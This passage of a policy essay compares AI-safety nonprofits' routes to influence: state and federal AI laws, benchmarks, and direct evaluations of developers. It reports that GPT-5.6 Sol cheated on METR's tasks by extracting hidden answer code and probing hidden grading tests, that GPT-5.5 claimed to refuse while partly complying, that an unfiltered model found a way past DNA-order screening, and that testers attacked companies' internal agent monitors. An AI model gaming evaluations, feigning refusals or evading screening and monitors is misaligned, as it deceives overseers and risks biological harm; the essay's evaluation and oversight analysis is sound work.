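Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have required audits but overridden some state AI laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would have set national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

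That month the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of state laws in exchange. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter.

By early December there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

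- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, and would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and the government could limit how fast their capabilities grow.

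These proposals give the safety groups much of what they asked for in September, although FRONTIER omits the binding standards. The letter may have had little influence on the proposals, because legislators had also heard about the summer's incidents with AI agents and the several whistleblowers that its signatories cited.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with support from both parties, though only one Republican backs it. Even if Congress had passed it in December, most of its measures wouldn't have started until mid-2028. The White House has moved faster without a new law, giving leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

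### What each route costs

Anyone who campaigns for AI laws faces well-funded opponents. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigning, and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. The total includes gifts from Anthropic, so not all of it was meant to oppose regulation. But Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reports that some of the largest super PACs wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them.

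One such lawmaker, Alex Bores, wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal election records for the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Much of Leading the Future's money came from an OpenAI executive or investors in the company, while Public First welcomed defeats for the industry's candidates. According to figures relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, who lost.

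The money spent on that one candidate could have paid for building WMDP about a hundred times, or for the Humanity's Last Exam prizes more than forty times. But the spending didn't reliably win elections. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in November lost. Bores thought the money spent on his race had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

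Campaign spending is also different from lobbying, which means trying to persuade legislators already in office. The election figures don't show what the sponsors of SB 1047 or SB 53 spent, and it may have been far less. SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0, so its sponsors evidently didn't need to outspend the whole industry.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. WMDP cost a little over $200,000, and at least two large developers have reported scores on it, or about $100,000 for each developer. Suppose that a lobbying campaign costs $5 million and has a one-in-five chance of producing a law that binds five developers. The expected cost for each developer bound is

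$5 million / (0.2 × 5) = $5 million.

On these invented figures, lobbying is the better use of money only if a legal duty is worth at least 50 times as much as a reported score. That is possible, because few reported scores have demonstrably changed a company's decision. But a legal duty to publish a document might also be worth little if the company can decide what goes in it.

The calculation leaves out later costs, and counting them would favour the law. New York will charge large developers for the office that oversees them. A nonprofit that wants to rerun its test on every new model has to find a donor or client to pay for it.

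### Speed, reach and force

A test can influence what companies report much sooner than a law can. xAI published a score on the Virology Capabilities Test within four months of the test's release. SB 53 took effect nearly two years after Wiener introduced its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed after large majorities had passed it. A benchmark's builders don't need anyone's approval, and they can correct mistakes quickly. The Center replaced WMDP's questions after seven weeks, while California's legislators needed a year to get a revised bill signed.

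Unlike a benchmark, a law applies to companies that would rather not take part. Meta, for example, published no WMDP or LAB-Bench scores for Llama 4, although both tests were free. Under California's SB 53, any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish its risk assessments for new models of that size. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026), so a company can't easily avoid all three states.

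SB 53 also covers models that the public never sees. About every three months, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. A nonprofit can run a benchmark on such a model only if the company gives it access.

Because of the size limits, however, a small company with a dangerous biology model may have no duties under SB 53. Newsom criticized SB 1047 for the same gap. An outside tester can test such a model as long as customers can use it, and SecureBio already runs BioTIER on models from ten developers.

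The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest to which SB 53's main duties apply, the maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue. Still, a lawsuit by the state could damage a company's reputation and expose documents it wants to keep private, whereas a developer that leaves out a benchmark score risks only criticism.

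### Reversal and credit

A developer can decide on its own to drop a benchmark from its next model report, whereas repealing SB 53 would take another act of California's legislature. Federal action is a greater danger to the state laws than repeal. Congress could override several of them at once, and Trump's order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. All three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, which suggests that an override has become less likely, but none has passed.

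It is hard to say how much of this any one group achieved. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener, the group itself and two other organisations. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was neither one of them nor an official sponsor of SB 53. But it had sponsored SB 1047, which the Assembly committee named as an inspiration for SB 53, alongside the European Union's AI Act and the experts' recommendations. New York and Illinois then borrowed from California. The Action Fund may therefore deserve some credit for laws in three states, but the governor's advisers, other campaigners and supportive companies also have claims to it.

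The first step is much easier to attribute for a benchmark than for a law. When xAI reports a WMDP score, it is clear whose test the company used, though it might have added the same safeguards without that score. SB 53 puts companies' duty in writing, but it is uncertain who brought that duty about.

### xAI's framework under SB 53

Laws and tests can also work together. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a new version of its safety framework. xAI stated that the framework complied with the law, and it copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into the document.

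SB 53 requires a framework to explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the Assembly committee observed that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". xAI therefore chose its own tests. It listed four for misuse (the Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench) and two for loss of control (MASK and a flattery test that Anthropic had introduced). The Center for AI Safety had helped build three of these tests and given prizes to two others.

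xAI named WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test in its August framework, before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law doesn't explain that choice. The Center's director advised the company.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and forbids false statements about its compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, the model exceeded the company's limit on lying, as measured by MASK, but the release broke only xAI's own policy. xAI's December framework still included that limit. If xAI met the law's size thresholds and had released a similar model in early 2026, California could have argued that it was breaking the law. SB 53 therefore gave some legal force to MASK, a nonprofit's benchmark that no legislator had voted on.

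This lasted less than six months. xAI had reserved the right to revise its list of tests, and in June 2026 it dropped all the tests, along with its numerical limits. SB 53 permits such a change if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law may encourage vagueness, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to stay below a particular score than a promise to weigh all the evidence. xAI's change fits that incentive but doesn't prove that the company was responding to it. Anthropic also moved away from pass-or-fail thresholds in early 2026, but its models were becoming too capable for the tests, which may also have been a reason.

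Legislators could close this gap by naming the tests in the law, but they would probably regret it. If SB 1047 had required WMDP scores, developers would now be legally required to run a largely saturated test. Newsom's advisers wanted governments to be able "to change the metrics altogether" as AI advanced. They pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which lets regulators consider benchmarks among other evidence when deciding which models pose a systemic risk.

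New York comes closest among the states to letting a regulator choose tests, because its regulator can write rules as needed to carry out the RAISE Act. The regulator might be able to require a particular test and replace it once models saturate it, though a developer could challenge such a rule in court. California's legislators removed a narrower rule-making power from SB 53 before passing the bill. If a regulator did start choosing tests, a nonprofit would have to persuade its officials that a benchmark was good enough to require, and developers would be lobbying the same officials.

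## Comparison with advising and testing for companies directly

Some AI-safety nonprofits work directly with developers by advising executives, helping design safety frameworks or testing unreleased models. They can learn far more this way than from a benchmark score, but the company decides who gets access and often has a say in what they publish.

### Hendrycks at xAI and Scale AI

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI on safety since 2023, the year Elon Musk founded the company. He also became an adviser to Scale AI in November 2024. Each company pays him a symbolic one-dollar salary, and he holds no xAI shares. He therefore has little to gain financially from xAI's success, but he still has an interest in developers using his tests.

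The Center's partnership with Scale AI began before the post at Scale AI, so the post doesn't explain it. The two had released WMDP eight months earlier and were already collecting questions for Humanity's Last Exam.

Personal contact seems to have mattered at xAI. The company's draft safety framework of February 2025 gave the expert virologists' average score on the Virology Capabilities Test two months before the test's builders published their paper, so somebody involved with the test had probably passed the figure on. Hendrycks is an obvious candidate because the Center helped build the test, but SecureBio also worked with xAI that year.

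Google has reported WMDP scores, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all used SecureBio's virology questions, although Hendrycks isn't known to advise any of them. xAI would therefore probably have used those tests eventually even without him. But xAI is the only developer discussed here that made a MASK score a condition of release, so Hendrycks's role is a more likely explanation for that choice than for its use of the biology tests.

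His position didn't give the Center's tests lasting influence over the company. While he advised xAI, the company released Grok 4 without a model report, released a coding model that exceeded the MASK limit, and then removed all the Center's tests from its framework. Outsiders can't check whether he argued against these decisions or talked the company out of something worse, because private advice leaves no public record.

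### METR and the first responsible scaling policies

In September 2023, METR, then still a team inside the Alignment Research Center, published a description of "responsible scaling policies", an early form of safety framework built on if-then commitments. Under such a policy, a developer would have to stop if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability. Anthropic adopted the first one that same month.

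Safety policies spread quickly among developers. METR's *Updates* lists eight companies that had one by February 2025, including Amazon, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and METR counted twelve that December. Few benchmarks have reached so many developers. METR's *Careers* claims only that the group "helped propose" these policies, which is fair because Anthropic wrote its own policy, governments then pressed companies for commitments at the Seoul summit, and SB 53 later required the largest developers to publish a framework.

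METR's policy work probably also helped the nonprofits that build tests, since companies needed tests to tell when their promises applied.

The promises have since become looser. xAI removed its numerical limits, and Anthropic now puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds. Anthropic has instead begun publishing risk reports, which argue at length that the danger from its models is acceptable and invite outside review. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company might later take on, and published METR's review alongside it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that by August 2026 the company had changed its own thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report.

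### What METR's reviews of Anthropic found

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) responded in May: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

The next report concerned models as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed the section on models pursuing goals that nobody intended. They worked from Anthropic's internal version, which included examples withheld from the public. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to Anthropic's training, and called the report "far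 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Based on examples withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too reassured, and no benchmark score would have corrected the mistake. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

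In November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the review's companion study estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Anthropic still decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz objected to that decision but agreed with the company's other main judgements.

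METR had helped invent this kind of policy, had seen Anthropic's private evidence and had published its doubts within days of the decision, but Anthropic kept to its own judgement. Working directly with Anthropic gave METR a better-informed opinion than outsiders could have, but it didn't give METR any more authority than they had.

### Time horizons and a model that cheated

METR also has its own measure, the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it isn't how long the model can keep running.

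To estimate it, METR times people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. With a horizon of 8 hours and β equal to 1, the model would complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. The estimate is reliable only if the set includes enough tasks that are long and hard for the model.

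METR runs this test itself and publishes the result, so a developer can't quietly change the scoring. The scoring mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, because the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts to cheat. According to METR (2026), the detected rate of cheating was the highest of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it.

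| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The lowest figure would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The last interval extends to more than five years of full-time human work. METR wrote that it did not consider any of the figures "a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities". A developer running the same tasks could have published whichever figure it preferred.

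Although the independent measure had failed, METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the general trend in AI and on OpenAI's own scores from other benchmarks, which the company had shared with it.

The evaluation also took place under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR reported that this review changed none of its conclusions. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information, and that readers shouldn't treat the work as formal oversight.

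### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI also gave SecureBio several pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol with the biology filters turned off. One version, called "railfree", also lacked the refusal behavior that models learn in training.

SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol four knowledge tests and three sets of agent tasks, and had its biologists question the model. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests, and on three of them it also outscored every model SecureBio had previously tested. Without OpenAI's Codex agent software, it scored about 54 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, 60 percent on a similar test of molecular biology and 68 percent on World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. World-Class Bio has 96 questions, so the reported gain of nine points over GPT-5.5 amounts to about nine questions.

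In one set of agent tasks, the model had to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers describing them. Its rebuilt tools achieved, on average, 82 percent of the originals' performance. In another set, the railfree version of the model reliably found a known way to get past a commercial system for screening DNA orders, although SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient for a real attacker. The version closest to the one OpenAI planned to launch refused the task.

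SecureBio expected its findings to help OpenAI reduce the risk of misuse, but didn't identify any changes OpenAI made as a result. OpenAI already classified the model as High for biological risk, and SecureBio tested its safeguards with BioTIER only after the limited release. The model refused 66 percent of the high-risk prompts, compared with more than 90 percent for the best models. The assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra later that year is much better evidence of influence, because OpenAI afterward replaced a version that helped with evading DNA screening.

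Direct access gave SecureBio information beyond a score in its April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions, and the team also read records of the agent tasks. SecureBio found that the model sometimes said it was refusing and then did part of the task. When asked to plan a protein-design project with potential for misuse, the model included a refusal in every run, but many of the "alternative" plans it then offered met much of the marking scheme. An automatic grader that searched only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have counted these runs as safe.

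Mueller and Donoughe report that in 2025 SecureBio also supplied training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which developers used to filter the text that models learn from. They write that this work was "directly fed into the design of several frontier models". If so, it probably changed products more than any benchmark score discussed here. It had the same goal as RMU but used filtering instead of unlearning. However, Mueller and Donoughe don't name the models or give a measured effect, so outsiders can't confirm the claim.

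### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, is the best-known case of a developer paying for an outside test. Epoch introduced it in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch acknowledged the funding in a revised version of the paper in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent.

In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Critics also objected that OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could see most of the problems and solutions. Even a company that never trained on the problems themselves could use them to decide which kinds of mathematics to train its model on.

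Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see.

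The hidden set is a good answer to the worry about memorised solutions, because a model that had memorised the other problems would do noticeably worse on it. It doesn't resolve the complaint of the contributors, who thought they were giving their work to an independent test. Some might have refused if they had known who was paying for it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on the problems.

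### Other conflicts of interest

Scale AI both builds tests and supplies developers, and this conflict of interest became sharper in June 2025, when Meta bought almost half of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta, itself an AI developer, now part-owns one of the organisations behind WMDP and Humanity's Last Exam. The questions in both tests are public, so competitors can at least rerun the tests and look for bias.

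SecureBio has a similar double role. It licenses its tests to several developers, and it has received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, which developers founded. It also helps developers filter their training data and then grades their models on biology, so a poor result could reflect badly on its advice. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that it is willing to publish unwelcome results, since the 66 percent refusal rate was unflattering to OpenAI.

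The evaluators have tried to write rules for themselves. *Five Things* (2026), an issue of a biosecurity newsletter, describes AEF-1, a checklist from METR, SecureBio, Epoch AI and others for showing that an outside evaluation had enough independence, access and transparency. SecureBio's own principles, published around the same time, include keeping some questions hidden from developers. Such rules make evaluators easier to compare, but they don't remove anyone's financial ties.

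METR has gone furthest in avoiding company money. It is funded by donations, refuses payment from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of the leading developers. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million from other donors. It does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent of AI companies, because the tokens it receives are the companies' product and are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Open Philanthropy funded METR's parent organisation. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the pilot risk report that METR reviewed. Gyges adds that METR has only about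 35 employees and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

Gyges points out that these ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR still criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, October and November 2026. But in October and November it also agreed that the risk was low, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a reviewer with fewer ties would have agreed.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too and companies gain less by choosing friendly ones. This was difficult in METR's November study of AI-driven research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.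 The company said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern for a safety-minded company, but a company protecting its commercial lead would want to withhold the same information.

### Depth against reach

Some risks can't be seen from outside a company. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, people from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI, also successfully. A public benchmark couldn't have tested these systems, because they exist only inside the companies. Similarly, METR said its testers could see that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, but couldn't tell from a pre-release test whether further training would teach later models to hide their misbehavior.

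Direct work reaches fewer companies, though. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. It did the other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, without the companies' involvement. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the AI agents that companies use internally. By comparison, SecureBio runs BioTIER on models from ten developers.

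A developer with something to hide is the least likely to invite outside evaluators. Political pressure has made refusal harder, at least for the largest American companies. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In the same announcement, it gave a METR team "employee-like access" to the company. Under the new terms, METR may disclose whether Anthropic has removed anything and whether METR's findings depend on the missing material. This is a clear improvement on a simple veto, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

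Outsiders can follow a public test much more easily than work done directly for a company, as xAI's breach of its own limit on lying showed. When METR and Anthropic disagree about a threshold, readers have to weigh two opinions about evidence they mostly can't see.

### Whether a famous benchmark earns an invitation

A nonprofit might accept the weaknesses of public benchmarks if a successful one led to this deeper kind of access. Hendrycks's career partly fits that hope. MMLU was already famous when xAI took him on, and it probably helped. But earlier in 2023 he had also organised a widely publicised statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so his reputation didn't depend on the benchmark alone.

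Personal contacts and scarce expertise explain METR's early access to developers' models better than a well-known test does. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude by March 2023, two years before it introduced the time horizon, and half of its twelve evaluations with developers came before that measure. Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation, had previously worked at OpenAI. Epoch AI's relationship with OpenAI also began before FrontierMath was public, and OpenAI funded the benchmark.

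SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the best evidence that publishing a benchmark leads to direct work with companies, but developers evidently wanted the questions, and access to the people who could write them, before the test was well known. SecureBio published the test in April 2025, and that year developers licensed its tests and commissioned assessments of unreleased models. However, OpenAI had used an early version of the virology questions before the paper came out, and xAI already had the experts' average score.

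Anthropic's choice of evaluators in October 2026 also counts against the claim. It named METR, SecureBio and Accenture, a consulting firm not known for any AI benchmark, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It didn't name the Center for AI Safety, which had helped build the most widely reported exam of any AI-safety nonprofit.

A good test can still show a company that a small group knows its subject. This may matter most for newcomers without contacts in the industry. But METR, Epoch AI and the Center all had other ways to reach the companies, so their experience is weak evidence about whether a test alone would be enough.
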